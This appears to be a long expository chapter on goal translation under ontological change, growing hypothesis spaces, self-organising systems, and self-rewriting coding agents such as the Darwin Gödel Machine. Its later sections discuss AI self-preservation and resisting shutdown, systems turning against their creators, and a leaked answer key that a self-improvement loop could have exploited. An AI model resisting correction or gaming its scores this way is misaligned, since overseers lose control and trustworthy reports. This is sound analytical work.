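A learner that raises the degree of its polynomials still labels points on the same line, but an agent may also change how it describes the world. Its utility function scores the states on some list, and its prior gives each of those states a probability. If the agent replaces the list with a better one, neither function has a value for the new states.

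In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) uses the term "ontological crisis" for the problem that arises when an agent's goal is defined in terms of its ontology, or model of its environment, and that ontology changes. In one of his examples, an agent that knows only classical physics has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts a quantum model, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. The agent hasn't chosen to change its goal, but it can no longer work out which states satisfy that goal.

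### Translating a utility function

De Blanc's models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and that state produces an observation. A model therefore consists of a table of transition probabilities *T*ˣ for each action *x*, and a table *A* that gives the probability of each observation in each state. The actions and observations themselves stay the same when the model changes. (He leaves open what to do if the agent's sensors or motors change too.)

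The translation φ turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state is the average utility of the old states it corresponds to. To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a map in the other direction, φ⁻¹, which need not be an exact inverse, so that each model can simulate the other. Translating a new state into the old model, applying an action there and translating the result back should give something close to what the new model predicts directly. The observations should also match.

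He measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*(*P* ‖ *Q*), which is zero if *Q* gives the same probabilities as *P* and grows as *Q* becomes a worse approximation. With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the aim is to minimise

Σ[*x*] (*D*(*T*₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹*T*₀ˣφ) + *D*(*T*₀ˣ ‖ φ*T*₁ˣφ⁻¹)) + *D*(*A*₁ ‖ *A*₀φ) + *D*(*A*₀ ‖ *A*₁φ⁻¹).

In his worked example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program started from random values and made small improvements until it could find no more. The best of ten runs gave this translation:

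| Square in the new model | Square in the old model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 | 4 |

The right end of the new corridor gets a utility of 1 and every other square gets 0, as one would hope.

### Where the translation is arbitrary

The right end is an easy case because the agent can see when it is there. Suppose its goal had been to stand on the second of the four squares. The same translation gives the new second square a utility of 1 and the third about 0.5. Whether those values are correct depends on why the programmers chose the square. If they wanted the agent one step from the left end, the third square should have a utility of 0. If they wanted it two steps from the right end, the third square should have a utility of 1 and the second 0. The calculation of φ uses no information about the goal, so it can't distinguish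 these cases.

The method can also fail to identify what the goal refers to. Suppose the old model has two rooms that look alike, behave alike and are equally easy to enter, and the goal is to be in a particular one of them. Swapping the two rooms in the translation leaves the mismatch unchanged, so the method cannot determine which room is the right one.

De Blanc observes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it, but the middle square of the new corridor comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276. Goals can blur too. If the agent returned to its four-square model, the goal of standing on the second square would come back with a utility of 0.85 there and 0.14 on the third. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it is impractical for large models. His program also found several local optima, so the result may depend on where the search starts.

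Some concepts are certain to survive a change of model. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two models that make the same predictions about two observable things, *X*₁ and *X*₂, but explain them with different hidden variables. In each model, anyone who knows the hidden variable can learn nothing more about *X*₂ from *X*₁. They prove that the old variable is guaranteed to be a function of the new one exactly when one can work out the old variable from *X*₁ alone and from *X*₂ alone. This condition is necessary because the new model might use either *X*₁ or *X*₂ itself as its hidden variable.

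The temperature of a gas at equilibrium meets the condition. Two distant regions of the gas have the same temperature, and once that temperature is known, the details of one region don't help predict the details of the other. So de Blanc's agent might keep its goal if its programmers had defined that goal in terms of temperature itself rather than atoms. Demski and Garrabrant make a similar point about people, who can keep their values when their theory of physics changes because those values concern high-level things.

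Such variables do not always exist, though. The theorem also requires the two models to agree about the observations, and agents often change models because the old one predicted badly. The agent needs three moves to get from the left end to the right end of the old corridor, and four in the new one.

### Savage's fixed list

Probabilities raise the same problem. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory, a standard foundation for expected utility, starts with a fixed set of states and a fixed set of consequences, and an act assigns a consequence to every state. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences among acts satisfy certain axioms chooses as if maximising expected utility, with definite probabilities for what might happen. New evidence can rule out states or shift probability between them. But Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by other numbers, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there, as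 *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out. A state missing from the original set has no probability at all, so Bayes' rule can't update it.

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) lets the list of possible states grow. A state specifies what each available act would lead to, so two acts and two possible consequences make 2² = 4 states. Discovering a third consequence raises this to 3² = 9. Discovering a third act instead makes 2³ = 8, because each old state splits in two. Columbus, for example, discovered a new consequence. He could plan for reaching India or sinking on the way, but not for finding a continent he had never heard of.

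Their rule is that if *s* and *s*′ are old states with positive probability, and *P*⁺ is the agent's probability after the discovery, then

*P*⁺(*s*)/*P*⁺(*s*′) = *P*(*s*)/*P*(*s*′).

If an old state has split, the rule applies to the total probability of its parts. Karni and Vierø derive the rule from assumptions about preferences, chiefly that a discovery does not change how the agent ranks two acts that differ only on the old states.

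Suppose a coding agent thinks a test is failing because of a bug in the code (probability 0.5), a mistake in the test (0.3) or the wrong version of a library (0.2). It then realises that another agent may have overwritten a file. If it gives this new possibility a probability of 0.2, it multiplies the old probabilities by 0.8, which makes them 0.40, 0.24 and 0.16 and keeps them in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2. If the agent later rules out the overwritten file, ordinary Bayesian updating restores the original probabilities.

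The rule does not determine the 0.2, and the agent's decision may depend on that number. Suppose rewriting the code gains 10 points if the code has a bug and loses 6 otherwise. Before the discovery, rewriting had an expected gain of 2 points. Now it is worthwhile only if the new possibility gets a probability below 0.25. Karni and Vierø correctly reply that standard Bayesian theory does not determine the prior either. But this agent needs another number after every discovery, whereas a standard Bayesian needs a prior only once.

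Karni later generalised the result with Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020), so that a discovery can also eliminate old states. Another complication arises when somebody else brings up the new possibility. A contractor who mentions a possible extra cost may have a motive, which the client should consider. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025) deals with this by applying the rule only to possibilities that the better-informed client cannot rule out.

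### When the ratios should change

Some philosophers have extended the rule from complete states to statements in general. Mahtani (2020), in *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, argues against this with two cases. In the first, you are staying in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. You hear singing from the shower and give each of them a probability of 0.5 of being the singer. It then occurs to you that the flat may have a second tenant. A reasonable response is to lower both numbers equally, perhaps to 0.4, and give the second tenant 0.2.

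In the second case, someone is about to toss a fair coin, and you believe that the tails side always shows a lion. You give heads and the lion a probability of 0.5 each. You then realise that some coins have Stonehenge on the tails side instead. Heads should stay at 0.5 and only the lion should lose probability, so the ratio of their probabilities changes.

The two cases have the same starting probabilities and the same logical structure. Before the discovery, "a tenant" was equivalent to "Bob", just as "tails" was equivalent to "lion". No formal rule that uses only these facts can give the right answer in both cases. Applying the ratio rule to every pair of statements is worse, because "Bob" and "a tenant" began with equal probabilities and would have to stay equal, leaving the other tenant with probability zero.

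Mahtani's explanation is that people have attitudes towards possibilities they have not consciously considered. The second tenant would surprise you more in the home of close friends than in a building you were visiting for the first time. A program that stores only a list of probabilities has no such attitudes, so its designers would have to provide a substitute.

The ratio between the probabilities of two old possibilities can also change because the new possibility is relevant to them. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives an example in which you see your partner enter your best friend's house after claiming to be working late, and you conclude that the two are having an affair. Another friend then suggests that they may be planning a surprise party for you. You should now think an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship than you did before, although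 you had already considered both.

This can happen even when the old states only split into finer ones. Steele and Stefánsson imagine someone who does not know whether the local cinema is showing a thriller or a comedy, and then realises that the film's language may be easy or difficult. Suppose this person first gave each genre a probability of 0.5, but the cinema owner's tastes make easy language 80 per cent likely. If 70 per cent of easy films and 30 per cent of difficult ones are thrillers, the probability of a thriller becomes 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62.

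One could save the rule by dividing the change into two steps, so that the agent first adds the new possibility with the old ratios intact and then learns something that alters them. Steele and Stefánsson object that no new evidence prompts the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, divides the change differently, so that the agent first revises its set of possibilities and then extends its beliefs to them. He argues that Mahtani's cases show the need for a theory of the first step. Such a theory might explain why Stonehenge divides an existing possibility, tails, while the second tenant adds a new one.

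### A prior that already contains everything

*Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) discusses how a Bayesian should add a hypothesis after the evidence has arrived, and what prior to give it. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, avoids this problem by using a single class of hypotheses for every prediction task. The class contains all computable environments, and simpler ones get more prior weight, as in AIXI's mixture. If a physicist invents a computable theory today, the corresponding program has had a positive weight all along, and every past observation has already counted for or against it.

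The universal prior can also help an agent that has overlooked a program. In the earlier AIXI example, the two programs of 10 and 12 bits have weights in the ratio 4 to 1. If an agent that knows only these two finds an 11-bit program that fits its log equally well, the weights become 4 to 1 to 2, which preserves the old ratio. The new program's length determines its weight, which reverse Bayesianism leaves unspecified, although lengths depend on the choice of programming language. But if the first program predicts a reward at the next step and the other two predict none, the odds of a reward fall from 4 to 1 to 4 to 3. So the ratios between complete, competing hypotheses can stay the same while the odds of a statement about the world change, as in the surprise-party case.

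An agent that overlooks programs does not have the universal prior, however, and every bounded agent overlooks nearly all of them. There are about 2.5 × 10³⁰ strings of up to 100 bits. A computer that read a billion billion of them a second would take about 80,000 years to read them all, without running any. *Don't choose theories* (2017) acknowledges that Solomonoff induction, the method behind the universal prior, needs all theories in advance. A limited reasoner who thinks of a new theory has to redo the earlier calculations to include it, which requires the old data. There is no known way to estimate the prediction error when Solomonoff induction includes only some theories.

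A simpler substitute is a catch-all hypothesis, "something else". When the agent discovers a new possibility, it moves part of the catch-all's probability to that possibility. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that an agent can make much sense of a hypothesis whose content it cannot specify. Bayesian updating also requires the probability of each observation under each hypothesis, which "something else" does not determine. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, disagrees that catch-alls are defective. She argues that orthodox Bayesianism handles these discoveries well, because in making them the agent becomes able to distinguish possibilities more finely.

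Some current systems add states as they run. *BALAR* (2026) describes a language-model agent that asks a user questions and keeps probabilities for a set of possible states. To decide when to expand the set, the agent compares the entropy of its beliefs, a measure of how spread out they are, with a target, which is the entropy they would have if one state had most of the probability. With three states and a probability of 0.9 for the leading one, the target is about 0.57 bits. The coding agent's original beliefs about the failing test have an entropy of about 1.49 bits, far above the target. But the entropy of an agent that gave 0.95 to the wrong cause would not exceed the target, even if the true cause was missing from its list.

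Missing hypotheses are especially dangerous for an agent that commits early. Demski and Garrabrant point out that updateless decision theory makes sense only if the earlier self can foresee every possible situation. *Open-minded updatelessness* warns that an AI system might make a catastrophic commitment because its prior left out something important, such as an attitude to fairness.

### Goals that the prior does not translate

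Even unlimited computing power would not resolve an ontological crisis. An agent using the universal prior considers both the four-square and five-square corridors from the start, and its observations shift weight to the five-square one. But a utility function defined on four squares is still undefined on the fifth. AIXI avoids this problem because its reward is part of the percept, and percepts have the same form in every hypothesis. De Blanc finds that solution unsatisfactory because designers usually care about the world outside the agent, for which the reward is only a proxy.

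He suggests that programmers could define the goal in one model they understand and have it translated automatically into all the others before they turn the agent on. For the universal class, the translation would have to locate the goal in infinitely many programs, most of which contain nothing that resembles a corridor. Some of these programs also produce identical percepts but differ internally. For example, one might include a lamp that the agent can never detect, and another might leave it out. No evidence could change the relative weights of these two programs, but a goal about the lamp would have a different value in each.

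Wang and Hammer, in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, would give up the list of states altogether. They argue that standard decision models assume four things that a general-purpose AI lacks:

- a complete list of available actions, when a real system often has to construct its options
- probabilities for the states that each action leads to, when real actions have unforeseen effects and beliefs may contradict one another
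- a single function that scores every state, when real goals conflict and change
- enough computing resources to make the choice, when real problems arrive unexpectedly with different deadlines

Their own system, NARS, stores separate statements, each of which describes only part of a situation. If *w* is the amount of evidence about a statement and *w*⁺ is the amount that supports it, NARS records a frequency of *w*⁺/*w* and a confidence of *w*/(*w* + 1). Nine successes in ten trials give a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 0.91, while one success in one trial gives a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.5. The values for different statements do not have to add up to 1, so the coding agent could add "another agent overwrote the file" without lowering the values for its other explanations.

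The drawback is that NARS does not guarantee consistent beliefs, and Wang and Hammer accept that the goals it is pursuing may come to conflict with the goals it derived them from. NARS is also better suited to adding statements than to replacing the concepts in them. For example, if it stopped believing in atoms, a goal about atoms would still need to be translated into its new concepts.

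## Self-organising systems

An agent that adds a hypothesis or translates a goal uses some procedure to make the change. Structure can also change without such a procedure, as when sixteen copies of Claude divided up the work on a compiler through small conflicts over files. A neural cellular automaton shows how this happens in a system small enough to describe completely. In *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis*, Mordvintsev and colleagues (2020) trained grids of identical cells to grow a small picture, such as a lizard emoji, from a single cell.

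### A picture that grows and repairs itself

Each cell holds 16 numbers. Three set its colour, and a fourth, called alpha, marks whether it is alive. The other twelve have no assigned meaning, so training can turn them into signals between neighbours.

A cell's inputs come only from itself and the eight cells around it. For each of the 16 numbers, it receives its own value and two estimates of how steeply that value rises, one from left to right and one from top to bottom, which makes 48 inputs. The left-to-right estimate adds the three values on the right and subtracts the three on the left, counting the middle row twice. If a number is 0.5 in every cell on the right and 0 in every cell on the left, the estimate is 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. The inputs do not include the cell's position on the grid or the target picture.

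Each cell's 48 inputs go into the same small neural network, which has about 8,000 parameters. The network outputs 16 amounts to add to the cell's 16 numbers. At each step, every cell has a 50 per cent chance of skipping its update, so the cells do not depend on a shared clock. The program then resets a cell to zero unless the cell or one of its neighbours has an alpha above 0.1, so the living area can spread outwards by at most one cell per step.

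Training starts with one living cell, runs the automaton for a random number of steps, compares the result with the target picture and adjusts the shared network to reduce the difference. The trained automata behaved as intended for about as long as the training runs lasted. When Mordvintsev and colleagues ran them for longer, some patterns died out, some kept growing and some were almost stable. Training had scored only the picture at the end of a run, so it had not favoured rules that would keep the picture afterwards.

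To correct this, Mordvintsev and colleagues kept a pool of 1,024 grids and used the results of earlier runs as starting points for later ones. The rule then had to maintain a finished lizard as well as grow one. Some of the resulting automata could already regrow missing parts, while others might ignore damage, grow uncontrollably or destroy themselves. The researchers then erased random circles from some of the grids during training. This made repair much more reliable, even for rectangular cuts, which had not occurred in training.

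The finished picture is an attractor, a state the system returns to from a range of nearby states. When the lizard loses its tail, the cells beside the gap receive different inputs, and their updates change their neighbours' inputs, without any cell detecting that the tail is missing.

*Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (Masumori, Sato and Ikegami, 2026) studied this process in eight lizard automata with about 500 living cells each. The cells' internal numbers kept fluctuating after the picture had settled, even when no cell skipped an update. Damage in one place shifted the state of the whole system, which then gradually returned. Repair became significantly worse when Masumori and colleagues blocked small updates in cells far from the damage. So distant cells contribute to the repair, although each cell responds only to its immediate neighbours.

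The original experiments used a grid of 64 × 64 cells, so the whole automaton is a fixed set of 65,536 numbers with a fixed rule for updating them, and only the pattern changes. Changing the fixed parts can have large effects. For example, rotating the filters that estimate the slopes makes the same rule grow a rotated lizard.

The rule itself was adjusted centrally, by a training program that compared the whole grid with the whole target. The automaton therefore self-organises when it grows a lizard, but not when it learns the rule for doing so. Some versions also receive central input while they run. *A New Kind of Network?* (2026), a review of neural cellular automata, describes cells that receive a fixed signal from outside, such as a label for the desired result.

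### Networks that change size

Other systems add or remove parts of the network itself. An early example is Bernd Fritzke's growing neural gas of 1994, which represents data by a set of linked points. As *Approximate spectral clustering using both reference vectors and topology of the network* (2020) describes it, the procedure starts with two points. For each data item, the program moves the nearest point and its linked neighbours towards the item, and links the two points nearest the item if they are not already linked. It deletes links according to their age. The number of points can grow up to a preset maximum.

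In *Self-Motivated Growing Neural Network for Adaptive Architecture via Local Structural Plasticity*, Jia and Zhou (2025) train a network to control simple simulated machines by imitating an expert program. The network starts with only direct connections from inputs to outputs. If training keeps pushing a connection's weight up and down without a clear trend, the method adds a neuron on a parallel path between the same two endpoints. The method also regularly deletes some of the connections that are weak and have stopped changing.

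In a task of balancing a pole on a cart, these networks ended with 84 parameters on average. Without deletion, they ended with 6,128 and performed about equally well. Growth does not stop by itself in this design, because the program adds random connections when no existing one meets the criterion for growth.

*FlowGenesis* (Kazanskii, 2026) splits a neuron if its average activity keeps changing from one batch of training examples to the next. The new neuron gets almost the same input weights as the original, and the two share the original's output weights equally, so a weight of 0.8 becomes two weights of 0.4. The network therefore computes nearly the same thing immediately after the split, and further training can make the two neurons differ. The program also removes neurons whose activity is both low and steady. On each dataset, networks that started at different sizes ended at similar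 sizes.

It is debatable whether these networks organise themselves. Nobody plans the final network in Kazanskii's program, but a central routine controls each change. At each check, it ranks all the eligible neurons and splits those with the highest scores, up to a limit.

The networks in Plantec, Pedersen and colleagues (2024), *Evolving Self-Assembling Neural Networks*, are closer to the cellular automaton. New connections may form from input neurons to hidden ones, between hidden neurons, and from hidden neurons to outputs, with a probability that depends on the internal states of the two neurons. An existing connection may disappear with a probability that depends on its own state. An evolutionary algorithm chose the shared rules beforehand, but the connections keep changing while the agent acts and receives rewards. Some networks start with no connections. In a foraging task where the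 food sometimes moved to the other end of the track, networks that could rewire themselves did better than those that could change only their weights.

| System | What changes as it runs | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural cellular automaton | The living cells and their states | The grid, the filters and the shared update rule |
| Growing neural gas | The points, their positions and their links | The growth procedure and the maximum number of points |
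| Jia and Zhou | Hidden neurons, connections and weights | Inputs, outputs and the rules for growth and deletion |
| Kazanskii | The number of neurons, their connections and weights | The rules for splitting and removal, and the limits on size |
| Plantec and colleagues | Connections and weights | The number of neurons and the rules they share |

A self-organising system is much easier to analyse if it has a maximum size. If a network can never have more than 200 neurons, one can describe it as a fixed network of 200 neurons with some switched off. Its reachable family is then no larger than the hypothesis class of that fixed network.

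### Systems that make new kinds of part

A dynamical system is normally a rule for how a fixed list of quantities changes over time. A model of rabbit and fox populations, for example, has two variables. The fox population can fall to zero, but the equations cannot add a third species. In "The Barrier of Objects" (1996), Walter Fontana and Leo Buss argued that theories of this form leave out how molecules react to produce new kinds of molecule, which happens constantly in chemistry. They wanted a theory of "constructive" dynamical systems, in which the parts make other parts.

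In their artificial chemistry, the molecules are functions written in the lambda calculus, a simple notation in which functions can take other functions as inputs. When two collide, one takes the other as its input. The result, also a function, joins the mixture. The program then removes a function at random to keep the total constant.

Suppose the mixture starts with many copies of two functions. The function I returns whatever it receives. The function K takes any *x* and returns a new function that always returns *x*. When K collides with I and takes it as input, the result is a third function, which always returns I. If K takes that function as input, it produces a fourth, and so on without end. A model with one variable for I and one for K is incomplete after the first of these collisions.

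The function I also copies anything it is applied to, since it returns its input. In Fontana and Buss's simulations, functions that copied themselves or each other tended to take over. When the researchers ruled out copying, groups of functions emerged that kept producing one another, so the group persisted while its members were replaced. Fontana and Buss called such a group an organisation.

One can correctly reply, as in the universal-machine argument, that the state space was fixed all along. A program can list every expression in the lambda calculus, so the state of the mixture is a count for each expression, with nearly all counts zero. The rule for collisions never changes. But this description is much less useful for predicting what the mixture will do.

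Suppose, in a simpler chemistry, that the molecules are strings of A's and B's that can join end to end. A model with one variable for each string of up to 20 letters would need about 2.1 million variables, and more than 4 trillion ordered pairs of strings might react. A flask of 1,000 molecules contains at most 1,000 kinds, so at least 99.95 per cent of the variables are zero at any time. Measurements of the kinds present may reveal little about how the rest would react. The lambda calculus is harder still because it can express any program, so no general procedure can determine whether a given function could ever appear in the mixture.

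A physicist first chooses the relevant quantities, such as position and momentum, and then writes laws for how they change. Giuseppe Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman argue in "No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere" (2012) that nobody can do this for evolution, because the relevant quantities include the functions of organs and the ways organisms can live, and evolution keeps producing new ones.

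Longo and colleagues give the example of the swim bladder, a gas-filled sac that helps a fish stay at a given depth. They trace it back to the lungs of earlier fish. Once swim bladders existed, a worm or bacterium could evolve to live in one. The swim bladder made this new way of life possible without causing it, a relation they call enablement. They compare listing what could evolve to listing every possible use of a screwdriver. New uses depend on what else exists, so they see no way to complete the list or assign probabilities over it.

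Here too one can define a larger fixed space. A fish consists of atoms, and physics describes each atom in the same terms whatever organs the fish evolves. One can also list genomes. A stretch of DNA 1,000 letters long has 4¹⁰⁰⁰ possible forms, or about 10⁶⁰². But neither list has an entry for "swim bladder", and a biologist wants to know which genomes would produce one and what else could then live there. The answer depends on the other organisms around. Longo and colleagues are therefore more convincing about which theories are useful for prediction than about whether a complete description could exist. (An agent that already has every possible program in its prior makes a similar trade when it discovers a new category.)

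### Intelligence as a process

In *Open Ended Intelligence*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) apply the idea of a changing state space to the study of minds. They start from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition, which measures intelligence by "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition assumes that an agent, a boundary around it and a goal already exist. Weinbaum and Veitas want to explain how these come to exist.

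They define open-ended intelligence as a process in which a varied population of interacting agents becomes increasingly coordinated. Evolution is their most important example. A wing solves a problem, but one can state that problem only after something has begun to fly. They consider the process that produced the wing intelligent in a deeper sense than a system that solves problems it is given.

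Weinbaum and Veitas also distinguish this process, which they call individuation, from ordinary self-organisation. The lizard automaton moves towards an attractor in a fixed state space, whereas in individuation the number of variables and the relations between them can also change. They compare individuation to a self-modifying program in which code changes data and the data then change the code, although such a program can still run on a fixed machine.

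They suggest measuring open-ended intelligence by combining two quantities. The first, integration, is the sum of the agents' individual entropies minus the entropy of the whole group. Two agents that each behave like a fair coin have an integration of 0 bits if they are independent, and 1 bit if one always copies the other. Copying alone is not very intelligent, so the second quantity, operational complexity, is meant to reflect how many different things the group can do.

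The proposal is not yet usable. Weinbaum and Veitas do not specify how to combine the two quantities. They write that fully independent agents have the highest operational complexity, but their formula gives them a score of zero, because it averages how much information one part of the group carries about the rest. They call the formulas simplified and preliminary, and say it is unclear whether anyone can measure individuation in general. They had not simulated the process, and thought its products would be hard to predict and therefore hard to use.

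### Goertzel's case against the risk arguments

Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky argue that a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity while pursuing a badly chosen goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Goertzel (2015), in *Superintelligence: Fears, Promises and Potentials*, objects that these arguments apply mainly to one kind of AI. His case runs roughly as follows:

1. Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's arguments concern systems that maximise a reward or a fixed utility function.
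2. Goals only partly guide real intelligent systems, including people, who acquire new goals as they develop.
3. The most powerful AI systems will probably be self-organising and will revise their goals too. A system that is free to create very different successors has an advantage over one that must preserve its identity and its goal.
4. People will build and teach the first of these systems, so their values will not be a random choice from all possible values.
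5. The arguments therefore show that a catastrophe is possible, but not that it is likely.

Goertzel is right that a random choice of goals is a poor model of how people build AI, but the point also applies to reward maximisers, so it does not depend on self-organisation. He also tends to agree with Bostrom and Yudkowsky that an AI with human-friendly goals would probably lose them if it could modify itself freely. If so, careful teaching at the start offers less reassurance than his fourth premise suggests. His optimism then depends on what systems with changed goals would do. He suggests, for example, that they might go somewhere else and leave people alone, but he accepts that there are no guarantees.

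### Would a self-organising system acquire stable goals?

A capable system may come under pressure to have coherent goals even if nobody designed it to maximise anything. Suppose a system has A, prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and will pay a cent for each swap to something it prefers. After three swaps it has A again and is three cents poorer. Systems that avoid such losses will have more resources, and developers are likely to keep systems that pursue a task consistently. Omohundro's argument that AI systems will tend to protect themselves also doesn't require a designer to have intended this.

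These pressures are limited, because the system loses money only if somebody offers it trades that exploit its inconsistent preferences, and a system whose preferences are consistent today can still have different ones next year. Goertzel also doubts that utility maximisers would win a competition between AI systems, though he does not expect such a simple competition.

But his third premise creates a problem for his conclusion. If AI systems freely create successors, the ones whose successors obtain more computing power will tend to become more common. The population may then get steadily better at acquiring resources, although no system in it has a fixed goal. People who need the same resources could still lose them.

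Goertzel's own account of motivation has also moved closer to the view he criticised. In 2015 he suspected that self-preservation was an idea taken from animals, and that advanced AI systems might go far beyond it. His later essay *Open-Ended Motivations* gives an open-ended intelligence two key subgoals, individuation and self-transcendence. It describes individuation as essentially the survival of the individual under uncertain conditions and with limited resources. Self-transcendence means turning into something fundamentally different. A system with both subgoals might resist being switched off, and its creators could not reliably predict its later goals.

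The later essay argues that no open-ended intelligence would cover the universe with paperclips, because doing so would destroy the system. Goertzel allows that a paperclip maximiser may be possible, but would classify it as a "rogue physical process" comparable to an atom bomb, not as a general intelligence. Relabelling the machine does not make it less likely or less dangerous.

Open-endedness does not make a system safe either. Natural selection is a leading example of an open-ended process, and Goertzel himself calls it extremely cruel and wasteful. Some of the early neural cellular automata kept growing past the edges of their picture, although they had no goal of spreading and calculated no reward as they ran. This was harmless, but a self-organising system could do damage in a similar way without having any goal.

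### Can either side test its view?

Goertzel's position makes few testable predictions. He writes that one can often identify an open-ended system's goals in hindsight, but generally can't predict what they will be after it transforms itself. Almost any behaviour would be consistent with this claim. He also suggests some useful experiments, such as testing when less capable AI systems cooperate with their creators at first and turn against them later, and whether their relationship with those creators affects this.

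Those who expect a utility maximiser face a similar objection. Goertzel accepts that a utility function might be able to model any finite system, but compares this to Ptolemaic epicycles, the extra circles that astronomers added to make their theory fit the planets' movements. Everitt and colleagues' construction shows that any ordinary policy is optimal for some utility function. Such a function exists both for an automaton that maintains a lizard pattern and for one whose pattern dies out, so its existence explains very little.

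Attributing a goal to a system explains more if the goal is much simpler than the behaviour and predicts what the system will do in new situations. "Keep this picture intact" meets both conditions for the automata trained on circular damage, since it correctly predicts that they will repair a rectangular cut. No cell stores that goal, and nothing in the running automaton calculates how well it is doing. Self-organisation therefore does not exclude stable, goal-like behaviour, and Goertzel cannot infer from the lack of an explicit utility function that arguments about goals do not apply. Testing whether those arguments apply to a system would require disturbing it in new ways and seeing what it restores.

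## How present systems rewrite their code and weights

No cell in the lizard automaton can change the rule that all the cells follow. A self-rewriting coding agent can change its own program. Most of these agents work in a loop:

1. Choose one of the versions of the agent made so far as the parent.
2. Have the parent study the tasks it failed and suggest an improvement.
3. Have it write the improvement into a copy of its own code.
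4. Run the new version on a benchmark.
5. Keep the new version or throw it away.

The language model that does the writing usually has frozen weights, so the loop changes only the scaffold.

An early example is STOP, the Self-Taught Optimizer, by Zelikman and colleagues. It started as a short program that asks a language model to improve other programs. The researchers had it improve itself and judged each new version by how well it improved the other programs. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that Gödel Agent instead replaces parts of its own program while that program is running, a technique called monkey patching.

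SICA, the Self-Improving Coding Agent, can edit its entire code base. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the version with the best benchmark results makes the next edit. One sub-agent studies earlier versions and proposes a change, another writes the code, and a separate check follows. Always building on the best version is a form of hill climbing, which can get stuck when progress requires a change that lowers the score at first.

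### The Darwin Gödel Machine

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced the original Gödel machine's proofs with benchmark scores and kept an archive of many versions instead of hill climbing. Their deliberately simple first agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and had only a command line and a tool for viewing and replacing whole files.

The chance that an agent becomes the next parent rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it already has. An agent that solves 40 per cent of the tasks but has many children may therefore have a lower chance than one that solves 20 per cent and has none. Every agent in the archive has some chance of being chosen. A new agent enters the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

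Testing every agent on a full benchmark would be expensive, so each one first attempts ten tasks. Agents that can still edit code go on to 50 more, and the most promising are tested on 200 in total. (These are the numbers for SWE-bench, a set of real bugs and feature requests from Python projects. The second benchmark, Polyglot, covers several programming languages.)

After the search had produced 80 new agents, the best one solved 50.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, compared with 20.0 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, the score rose from 14.0 to 38.0 per cent on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark. The first agent scored about the same on both, so the 50 tasks were not easier for it. The gain was about a third smaller on the full benchmark, probably because the search had overfitted to the 50 tasks.

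The agents made the kind of improvements a human programmer might make. They changed the file tool so that it could show selected lines and replace a piece of text without rewriting the whole file. They also learned to attempt a task several times, take earlier attempts into account, and have a model pick the best solution.

Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested two simpler designs. In one, the original agent wrote every edit, so improvements in later agents never improved the editing. Scores rose early and then levelled off. The other design had no archive and always built on the latest working version, so a single bad edit held back every later version. The full system beat both designs on both benchmarks. Two ancestors of its best SWE-bench agent had scored worse than their own parents, so a hill-climbing search would have rejected them.

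Much of the improvement carried over to other models and tasks. When the researchers switched the model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the starting agent solved 19.0 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks and the best agent solved 59.5 per cent. The newer model therefore made little difference without the better scaffold. The agent developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, close to the score of the agent developed on Polyglot. The Polyglot agent transferred less well, scoring 24.5 per cent on SWE-bench, only 4.5 points above the starting agent.

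One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and incurred substantial model usage fees. The result was comparable to that of the best human-designed open-source agent at the time, but below those of the best proprietary agents. These scores are now mainly of historical interest because the models behind them date from 2024 and early 2025.

*Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports that an answer key was accidentally leaked in the code of both the Darwin Gödel Machine and its successor Hyperagents. The loop would have kept any edit that used the answers to raise the score, though the leak does not show that any agent used them.

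### What the successors can change

A high-scoring agent does not necessarily have high-scoring descendants. *Huxley-Gödel Machine* calls this the metaproductivity–performance mismatch, and proposes rating an agent by the benchmark results of its descendants. Suppose agent A solves 50 per cent of the tasks and its descendants average 45 per cent, while agent B solves 40 per cent and its descendants average 55 per cent. A search based only on each agent's own score ranks A higher, but the Huxley-Gödel Machine ranks B higher.

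Scoring an agent by its descendants is closer to the original Gödel machine, which also judged a rewrite by everything that would follow from it. Under certain assumptions, knowing the true score is enough to simulate a Gödel machine. A real search has to estimate the score from descendants it has already created and tested, so it has the least evidence about the newest agents.

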